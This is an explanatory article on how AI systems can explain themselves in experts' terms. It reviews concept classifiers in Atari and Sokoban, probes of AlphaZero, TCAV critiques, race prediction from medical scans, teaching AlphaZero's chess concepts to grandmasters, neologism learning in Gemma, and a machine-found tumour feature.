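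In the cycling task, by contrast, GPT-5.4 did worse with the guides. Without them, it searched for 257 seconds and found an optimal plan. With them, it ran the exact search for only about 60 seconds, switched to an approximate method and lost 18.6% of the benefit.

In a production task, the agent with the guides reported that its plan had passed 516 checks, but the plan exceeded Tuesday's limit on chicken production. The agent had left the limit out of its model and then out of its checks. The expert's methods had improved the agent's search in other tasks, but here the agent needed someone to point out the missing limit.

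## How can a system with unreadable features explain itself in the expert's own terms?

An expert can point out a missing limit on chicken production because the agent describes its plan in products, days and quantities. Explaining a neural network may involve a vocabulary mismatch, since no chess player has names for the thousands of numbers in a layer of AlphaZero.

A common attempt to make a network's decision more readable is the *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the input, usually pixels in an image, that most influenced the output. The map doesn't show the observer what to look for in those parts. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *FACE* that important pixels in a photo of an animal reveal little about which body part or visual cue the network used. A highlighted ear might matter for its shape, its fur or its colour. In a task with several steps, the observer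 must also guess whether a highlighted object is an obstacle, a tool or the goal.

### Borrowing the expert's concepts

In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the observer supplies the vocabulary and the system works out which terms matter. The system needs a simulator that predicts an action's effect and cost in a given situation, but the simulator's workings don't have to be readable to anyone.

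Their example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of platforms, ladders and enemies. The character starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The system's plan is to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key, for a total cost of 20. The observer proposes two foils: instead of jumping, the character could just move left, or it could attack the skull. (The real game has no attack, so the researchers added one for the example.)

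In the simulator, moving left fails and attacking has far too high a cost. The system could play both foils on the screen, but a person watching might still not see why the move was impossible or why the attack's cost was so high.

The system gives reasons using concepts that the observer associates with the game, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "skull on the left". For each concept, someone collects examples of situations with and without it and uses them to train a *classifier*, a program that detects whether the concept is present. The system can then describe any situation by listing which concepts are present and which are absent.

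The explanation for the first foil is that moving left requires no skull on the left, and there is one. For the second, it is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the whole plan costs 20. Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as a special case of model reconciliation in which the observer's task model starts out empty. The system has the new task of discovering each fact in the observer's vocabulary before stating it.

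### Finding the condition by elimination

To find out why an action failed, the system goes through these steps:

1. List every concept that is absent from the situation where the action failed. If the vocabulary includes the missing condition, it must be on this list.
2. Start from a situation in the plan or the foil and take some random steps to reach another one nearby.
3. Try the action there in the simulator. If it works, cross out every listed concept that is absent from this new situation, because the action evidently doesn't need it. If it fails, leave the list alone.
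4. If the list is empty, report that the vocabulary is too small.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the number of samples reaches a set limit. Then give one of the remaining concepts as the explanation.

Suppose three concepts are false when the character walks into the skull: "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The system then finds that the character can move left on an upper platform where there is no skull, even though it is not on a ladder or holding the key. This one success rules out the ladder and the key as requirements for moving left.

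The system samples only situations near the plan and the foil because the explanation only has to be true there. Rules for the whole game would be much harder to learn.

To explain costs, the system uses a different kind of fact, of the form "this action costs at least k when these concepts are present". It estimates k as the lowest cost it has seen in such situations. Suppose attacks with a skull on the left have always cost 500 or more, while attacks on the lowest level have sometimes cost only 1. The system then sets k to 500 for "skull on the left" but only 1 for "on the lowest level". It looks for a minimum cost for each step of the foil until the total exceeds the cost of its own plan. It starts with one concept per step and adds more only if it has to. Here the attack alone is enough. However, "at least 500" would be false if even one attack with a skull on the left that the system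 never sampled cost less.

### How sure the system can be

A concept can survive elimination just by luck. If a skull is rarely on the left, nearly every successful move will happen without one there, whether or not skulls matter. The system therefore estimates the probability that the concept really is a condition.

Let q be the probability assigned to this at the start, and p the share of all situations in which the concept is present. After n successful tries, all with the concept present, the probability is

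q / (q + (1 − q) × pⁿ).

The term pⁿ is the chance that an irrelevant concept would be present all n times. If q is 0.5, a concept present in half of all situations reaches 0.999 after ten successes, while one present in 99.9% of situations reaches only 0.525 after a hundred.

The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common in successful cases as anywhere else, and that the classifiers make no errors. The full method allows for classifier errors by lowering a concept's probability when the action works without it, and removing the concept only when the probability falls below a cutoff.

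The system gives an explanation only if the explanation's probability is above a chosen threshold. Sreedharan and colleagues want this safeguard partly because explanations built from a user's own concepts could easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias. But a threshold can also suppress correct explanations. In their tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the system found the right condition for all four foils, though the probability was only about 0.5 for three of them, so a threshold of 0.6 would have withheld those three explanations.

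### When the vocabulary is too small

If the observer had supplied only "on a ladder" and "holding the key", the successful move on the upper platform would have emptied the list. An empty list would mean that the system can't explain the failure in the terms it has. It could then prompt the observer for more concepts, perhaps with a saliency map of the situation as a hint, and test each new one in the same way.

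This signal is valuable but can fail to appear. Suppose the vocabulary includes "on an upper platform" but nothing about skulls, and every successful move left in the sample happens to be on an upper platform. The system would then explain that moving left requires being on an upper platform, which is false. More samples from the lowest level would expose the error.

### What the experiments found

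The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote ten concepts per screen themselves and made sure these covered the failures. For Sokoban, 13 students played the game and described concepts they thought relevant. The researchers kept 18 concepts for one variant and 32 for the other, and their classifiers were over 99% accurate on average.

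The search found the right condition or cost in every case. But the researchers tested the cost search only on Sokoban, where some pushes cost 10 instead of 1, so the attack that costs 500 is an illustration. These games also have concepts that are easy to detect. A classifier for "White's king is a little unsafe" would probably make more mistakes, and a chess player might struggle to supply consistent examples.

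The user studies involved 100 university students. In one study, 20 students compared an explanation that named the missing condition with one that showed only which action had failed and where. Nineteen found the first more useful. Another 20 compared explanations of cost. In the main results, 16 of them preferred the concept-based version to a list of what each action cost, but the paper's appendix gives the number as 14. The difference matters because, if participants had chosen at random, 14 or more would have preferred the concept-based version about 6% of the time, and 16 or more less than 1% of the time. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for conditions and 3.2 for costs.

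The remaining students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game restarted and showed either the missing condition or a saliency map that highlighted an area including the switch. The 23 players who saw the condition solved the puzzle in 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, compared with 134 seconds and 53 steps for the 25 who saw the map. The researchers discarded 12 of 60 responses because those players did not report looking at the explanation.

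The difference is large, but the task suited explanations based on concepts. Learning that the switch must be on practically solves the puzzle, whereas the saliency map shows only that something near the switch matters. The result does illustrate what saliency maps leave out, but the players were newcomers learning a rule, so the study can't show that concepts would help an expert judge a system's decisions.

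These explanations describe how the task works in the simulator, which is enough to show why a foil fails. They don't show whether the system considered skulls or switches when it chose its own plan. Finding that out requires looking inside the network.

### Looking for chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it might not have used human concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for these concepts with *linear probes*. A probe is a simple formula for predicting a concept from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. If it works on positions that were not used to fit it, the activations contain information about the concept in an easily accessible form.

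The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. Their concepts included whether the player is in check, whether they have both bishops, and more complicated scores for king safety and mobility from the chess program Stockfish 8. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

A probe might succeed just because a concept is easy to compute from the board, so McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. For many concepts, accuracy was low on both, and it stayed low in the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and typically levelled off around layer 10 of 20. AlphaZero had evidently learned to compute something close to many human concepts.

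The match was incomplete, and for some concepts it got worse with training. The probe for Stockfish's score of threats became more accurate at first, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. The researchers also extracted patterns from the later layers without using human concepts. Most of these patterns remain unexplained, and some may be concepts that people lack.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show that the system uses the concept

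Suppose a route planner's network receives the date and time. A probe could probably predict "school run" from its activations, because weekday mornings in term time are easy to identify from that input. The network might still choose routes without using any information about school traffic.

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from six of Stockfish's scores. Material, meaning the value of the pieces, became important early in training, followed by king safety and mobility. Stockfish's "imbalance" score ended up with a weight near zero, yet probes could predict it from the early layers, though not from the last one. The information was present in the network, but the evaluation apparently didn't use it directly.

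This comparison is better evidence than a probe alone that the network uses a concept, but it is still correlational, a limitation that McGrath and colleagues acknowledge for concept-based methods in general. They also studied only the network, while AlphaZero also uses search to choose its moves.

### Concept vectors and their critics

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which extends probing. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects striped images and random other images and records the activations of one layer for each. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped images' activations from the others. The *concept vector* is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,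 Clever Hans*, 2026).

Let h(x) be the activations for image x, v the concept vector and f the network's score for "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v.

S(x) measures how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If the zebra score rises for 90 out of 100 images, TCAV is 0.9. A random direction should give about 0.5.

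The result depends on which random images the researcher chooses. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that using more of them makes the vector more stable, but the TCAV score may keep fluctuating if many images have a sensitivity of zero. This is because TCAV counts only whether a sensitivity is positive, so 0.001 counts fully and −0.001 doesn't count at all. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat this jump as a fundamental flaw and replace it with a smooth function, so that tiny changes in sensitivity have only tiny effects on the score. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) adds that TCAV is open to deliberate attack.

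A more stable score could still point to the wrong concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network to classify skin lesions, then tested it on images to which they had added a microscope-lens artifact. The network could not have learned to rely on the artifact because it was absent from the training images. Yet as the correlation between the artifact and melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artifact rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. Scores based on concept vectors were also well above zero. Both methods were picking up a pattern in the test images that the network had not learned.

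Rane and colleagues' own method considers all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. When two concepts overlap, the one that contributes more gets the shared part. When the training images didn't contain the artifact, the method attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to it. As the artifact became more common in the training images, its share rose to as much as 43%.

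The method is still far from exact. In simulated images where the researchers knew each concept's true importance, its error at two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22, where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best competing methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. The unexplained remainder is useful, like Sreedharan and colleagues' empty list, because a large one may mean that the vocabulary lacks an important concept. It may also mean that the network represents the concepts in a way that a linear method can't detect.

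Some methods extract concepts from the network automatically, so the observer doesn't have to supply them, but the extracted concepts may not be the ones the network uses. For pictures of rabbits, Bhusal and colleagues found that an earlier method, CRAFT, ranked "head" as the most important concept, while their own method ranked "fur" first. Even if "head" seems more natural to a person, that isn't evidence that the network uses it. They tested such concepts by rebuilding the network's activations from the concepts alone and checking whether its predictions stayed the same. On pictures of trains that the network had originally classified perfectly, accuracy fell to 40% with CRAFT's concepts and stayed at 100% with theirs. Their method had an advantage in this test because it selects concepts that preserve the predictions, but CRAFT's result still shows that a readable set of concepts can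 leave out much of what the network needs to make its predictions.

### Race in medical scans

In all these examples, someone could at least suggest a concept to test. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describe a case where experts could not suggest one. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

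The researchers then tried to identify the responsible feature. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 at best, patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density hardly affected the networks' performance, and in most cases they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. Performance also stayed high after a filter removed everything but fine texture, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as x-rays.

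Saliency maps did not help either. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, performance dropped, but the AUC was still at least 0.67. No region consistently accounted for the predictions, so a radiologist would have learned very little from the maps.

Gichoya and colleagues warn that diagnostic networks appear to use race to produce different results for different groups. Their experiments don't establish this, because they trained the networks specifically to predict race. The study also relied on self-reported race, which is a social category, and covered only Asian, Black and White patients.

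Later research has identified some sources of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether it lies in the grey levels of the pixels rather than in the structure of the body. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, the number of pixels at each grey level is enough to identify race, without any information about where those pixels are. They also credit Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, with showing that technical factors such as the view from which the x-ray is taken contribute a lot. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well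 but not race, and that what they did pick up about race seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe the signal in radiologists' words. They trained a network to predict race from chest x-rays, with about 75% accuracy, and selected the images it most confidently classified as White or Asian. AI models then proposed differences between the two sets and ranked the differences by how well each one separated the sets. The descriptions for White patients included a type of implanted catheter ending at a particular point near the heart and breathing tubes at a particular height. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten descriptions were of normal findings.

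Shen and colleagues conclude that differences in medical practice, rather than anatomy, largely drive the predictions. The descriptions are useful leads because a radiologist can check them, but they show only what differs between the two sets of images. On a benchmark with known answers, the method's top description scored 47%. Catheters and tubes don't easily explain how Gichoya and colleagues' networks succeeded with a ninth of an image or with images that no longer looked like x-rays. The networks probably use several signals, and the devices may be one of the few that people can name.

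The evidence on whether diagnostic networks actually use race is more reassuring. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict race from its activations. The classifier's AUC was only 0.64. They also summarise Glocker and colleagues' *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), which found about as much information about race in disease-detection networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs. Since the photograph network had never learned to diagnose anything, this suggests that the diagnostic networks had learned to use race only slightly, if at all.

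Sutariya and Petersen also tried cropping x-rays to a box around the lungs. On images from a different hospital system, this reduced the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed diagnostic performance. On images from the original source, it did not reduce the AUC for race.

A more direct test is to change only the patient's race in an image and see whether the diagnosis changes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this with a generative model that separates information about race from clinical information and then alters the scan. This tests whether the diagnosis depends on information about race, while a probe can only test whether that information is present. But the generative model must change nothing else, which is hard to verify when nobody can list the features that carry information about race. If the altered scan also has slightly different contrast around the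 lungs, that difference might be what changed the diagnosis.

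## Can an expert learn a concept that only the system has?

When experts have no word for a feature a system relies on, its developers can try to teach them the concept behind it. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that seem to be missing from human games, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them from examples.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone do a task and contains nothing irrelevant. Each concept is a vector in the network, as in TCAV, but AlphaZero's own choices between lines of play replace the labelled examples that people would otherwise have to collect.

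### From a preferred line of play to a candidate concept

Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues pair the continuation it chooses with a clearly worse one from the same tree, and assume that some concept is more strongly present in the chosen one. They ignore pairs in which AlphaZero rates the two continuations about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

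Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse line. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept with vector v is present. The candidate concept is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which helps meet the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

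Taken literally, the problem has a useless answer. A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A working version needs a margin, for example that the left side exceed the right by at least 1. Suppose a layer has only three activations:

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 3) | (2, −1, 0) |
| After two moves | (5, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 3) | (2, 1, −1) |

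For v = (a, b, c), the two conditions are 2a − b ≥ 1 and 2a + b − c ≥ 1. The vector (0.6, 0.2, 0) satisfies both and has a sum of 0.8. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also satisfies both, and its sum of 0.5 is the smallest possible. The candidate concept is therefore whatever the first activation responds to.

The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations, so many vectors can satisfy a handful of inequalities by chance. To rule out some of these vectors, they also compare the preferred line with worse lines that branch off from it one or more moves later. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequalities.

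The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the inequalities held in 92% of new cases for a set of strategic themes in one of the later layers, and in 76% for the scores used by the chess program Stockfish. Pushing the activations in the direction of a theme's vector could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This suggests that the network uses these concepts, but the test used known themes, so it supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

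### Two filters

Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts using 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games. In each position, the final version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one chose different moves. AlphaZero probably learned whatever explains the final version's choices late in training. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

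The first filter tests whether a concept is *teachable*. For each vector, the researchers found other positions, called *prototypes*, in which the same inequalities hold. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

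Students trained on the prototypes improved much more. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved on random positions, so they evidently learned some general chess too. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, apparently because for most of them no early version of AlphaZero was ignorant enough to serve as the student.

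The second filter tests whether a concept is *novel*. As groundwork, Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the *rank* of each layer's activations, the number of independent directions in which they vary. For instance, if one activation is always twice another, the two add only one direction.

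| Games | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games have about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, although their board positions vary slightly less. This suggests that the network represents something in AlphaZero's games that is missing from the human ones. It doesn't show that the extra directions reflect good chess, or even that each corresponds to a concept.

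To measure a concept's novelty, the researchers rebuild its vector as closely as they can from k directions found in human games, then from k directions found in AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the first error minus the second, so errors of 0.30 and 0.20 give a score of 0.10. The researchers keep the concept only if the score is positive for every k they try. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

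The novelty filter can let through concepts that people already know. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions fit it better than the human directions do. The human directions come from games people played, which leave out ideas that players know but avoid as too risky. Schut and colleagues also accept that a "new" concept may be a familiar one that applies in unfamiliar arrangements of pieces.

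### Why the queen goes back to c1

In one prototype of such a concept, White's queen and rooks are on the kingside, the right half of the board from White's point of view, where Black's weakened king is on f8. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen away from the attack and back to White's first row.

The retreat reduces the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to reorganise. However, White's attack cannot break through, and according to AlphaZero, moving the pieces to the other side of the board is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. In its main line, a bishop and a rook follow the queen to that side. Seven moves after the retreat, a knight move attacks one of Black's rooks and uncovers an attack on Black's queen.

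The grandmaster who received this puzzle missed the idea. They chose Rxh5, thinking it was White's only way to reach equality, so they disagreed with AlphaZero about both the move and who stood better. Schut and colleagues suspect that a player who has been attacking on one side is inclined to continue there, while AlphaZero changes plans more readily.

They describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres across the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it. A player could not learn from the phrase alone when to give up an attack. Seeing Qc1 once would not help much either, because the next position where the same idea applies may not involve a queen or c1.

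### The test on four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won a world championship title of some kind. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. In two hours, the player chose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions and wrote down their thoughts.
2. In one hour, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives.
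3. In two more hours, they solved the same number of new positions based on the same concepts.

Chance decided which puzzles appeared before the lesson and which after. The players worked at home, and nothing told them which positions belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

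The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but only 7 of 16 matches both the improvement printed beside it and the earlier version of the study. In total, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

The clearest success was a concept on which one player's score rose from zero out of four puzzles to two. In one of the first four, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the provocation "clever".

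Another concept involved giving up material for space. Before the lesson, the player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, though not all the ideas behind it. After the lesson, in another puzzle, they rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because they thought Black could hold on to the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player did not learn the concept.

The players described moves as "something new" and "not natural", and some positions as very complicated. One grandmaster's comment counts against the claim of novelty. The grandmaster had wanted to sacrifice a bishop in a puzzle where AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move, and judged that move technically strong but still within the human perspective.

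### What else could explain the improvement

All four players improved. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, this would happen one time in 16. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four, with a reported standard error of 0.12. However, if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.32, and the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the published figures imply. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

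A bigger problem is that the players may have learned something more general. After an hour with 12 of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, anyone might start to look for quiet or unnatural moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level search for such moves anyway. They controlled for general learning in the network students by training some on random positions. The grandmasters had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether they learned these concepts or just AlphaZero's style.

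An answer also had to match AlphaZero's move to count as correct, and according to the earlier version, a matching move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Requiring a match can understate what people learned, since several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes after the lesson but then chose another.

The rule also counts every AlphaZero move as correct. In one drawn position, AlphaZero traded pawns in a way that ended Black's winning chances. The grandmaster objected that other moves also held the draw while giving a human opponent chances to make mistakes, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". Both evaluated the position as a draw, but they chose moves for different goals. A player who learned to copy that move would score better on the test but might do worse in tournaments.

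Finally, nobody can say exactly what the players learned. To describe each new concept, the researchers linked its vector to those of known concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The concept with the provoked pawn had its strongest links to "space" and "recapture", which apply to much of chess. The researchers admit that it isn't clear what the concept's examples have in common. A grandmaster who has learned the concept from examples may therefore be able to use it without being able to explain it to a student or notice when their version differs from AlphaZero's.

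### Giving a concept a word

Chess players can easily discuss forks and pins because they have words for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people also need new words, or *neologisms*, for machine concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a single unit in a network as a "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar word makes it easy for researchers to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment. With a new word, they would be reminded to check whether it does.

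One objection is that machines will come to share human concepts as they grow larger and better. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen again once systems surpass people. The AlphaZero evidence is consistent with this, since the probe for threats became less accurate as the program grew stronger.

Another objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. They largely concede this, but answer that communication would suffer if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't establish the claim in the title. They also accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

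A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The method adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and uses it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding, so that the model favours answers that show the concept over answers that don't. The model behaves exactly as before without the new word, because nothing else in it has changed.

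In one test, they trained a word on the answers that Google's model Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, Gemma replied in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe. Over 50 samples of each request, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average for the first and 3.2 for the second. The difference is modest, but a person can still learn from the word that Gemma rates refusals poorly.

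Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 2,100 examples each. On new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. The word for long answers was the weakest, closing 36%.

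They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. To test a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. Full descriptions, which another model had summarised from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonym for each concept.

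A description can pass this test and still mislead a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treat "lack" as a request to be brief, but a person who read it as a definition of the original word would learn almost nothing.

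A different problem arises with the word for wrong answers, whose description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, or to reply with random characters. The description produced answers that scored even higher for wrongness than those the new word produced, but someone reading it would expect gibberish rather than plausible errors. The test therefore shows whether a description steers the model, but not whether it describes the concept accurately.

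Most of these tests taught the model a concept that people already understood. The closest example to a concept that only a machine has was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Requests with that word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. The tests measured what models do with the new words, so they don't show whether people can learn such a word and use it correctly. The method also wouldn't transfer directly to AlphaZero, which outputs moves and evaluations and can't describe its concepts in words.

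### A tumour feature that pathologists learned to recognise

In medicine, experts have learned a machine-derived feature that they can also name. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' survival time from images of their tumour tissue, without specifying which features it should use. They then grouped small patches of the images by visual similarity, as measured by a neural network. The group with the highest predicted risk showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat, a pattern the researchers named the *tumour adipose feature*.

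Pathologists then learned to recognise the feature from teaching material that included 25 practice patches with it and 25 without. In a 2023 study, pathologists scored the feature in a separate set of archived colon cancers, and their scores predicted survival. Their agreement on whether the feature was widespread was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this as the first known demonstration that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

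This test has an advantage over the chess study because it measured success by patients' survival, not by agreement with the model. If the model had been wrong about the feature, the pathologists' scores would not have predicted survival.

Pathologists in Germany had separately described a warning sign very similar to the machine-derived feature. In this sign, known as SARIFA, tumour cells at the edge of the tumour touch fat cells directly. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser et al., 2024), by a team that included researchers behind both discoveries, compared the two. Of 175 patches with the machine-derived feature, 117 (67%) also showed direct contact, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 patches without the feature did. The overlap makes it more likely that both groups had found something real.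 It also means that experts could reach most of this concept without the machine.

The human version of the feature may be more precise than the machine's. Among 138 cancers without direct contact, 45 had the machine-derived feature, usually with a thin layer of other tissue between the tumour and the fat. These patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the rest, although 45 is too few to rule out a difference. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact is what matters, and that developers could use this to refine the machine's feature. They also found that two genes involved in processing fat were more active in tumours with the feature, which may explain why it predicts worse outcomes.

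A later review, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, adds that patients do worse when the machine-derived feature is widespread than when it is confined to a small area. Pathologists can assess direct contact on ordinary tissue slides without extra staining. But all the studies of direct contact in the review used past cases, so they don't show whether patients would do better if doctors used it to choose treatments. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature first found by deep learning that had entered routine practice.

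## How can a system find out what its observer does not know?

To fit an explanation to an observer, a system needs an estimate of what that person already knows, and people rarely write this down. When grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts, one judged a supposedly new move to be still within the human perspective. A teacher who had known this in advance might have picked a different example. Model reconciliation requires the observer's whole task model to work out which facts to correct.

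### Explaining to someone whose beliefs are uncertain

Suppose the driver in the detour example could also take a hill road home, which normally takes 12 minutes but takes 20 today because of roadworks. The planner recommends the 14-minute detour. It knows that the driver has missed one piece of news, but not whether it was the street fair or the roadworks. The table shows the travel times in minutes.

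| | Main road | Hill road | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's model | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| Driver who hasn't heard about the fair | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Driver who hasn't heard about the roadworks | 25 | 12 | 14 |

If the planner mentions only the fair, a driver who already knew about it will still think the hill road is two minutes faster than the detour. If it mentions only the roadworks, a driver who hasn't heard about the fair will still prefer the main road. If it mentions both, the detour is the fastest route in either driver's model.

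In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a *conformant* explanation. They define an explanation's *robustness* as the total probability of the models in which it works. If the planner thinks there is a 70% chance that the driver hasn't heard about the fair, an explanation that mentions only the fair has a robustness of 0.7. One that mentions both has a robustness of 1, so it is conformant.

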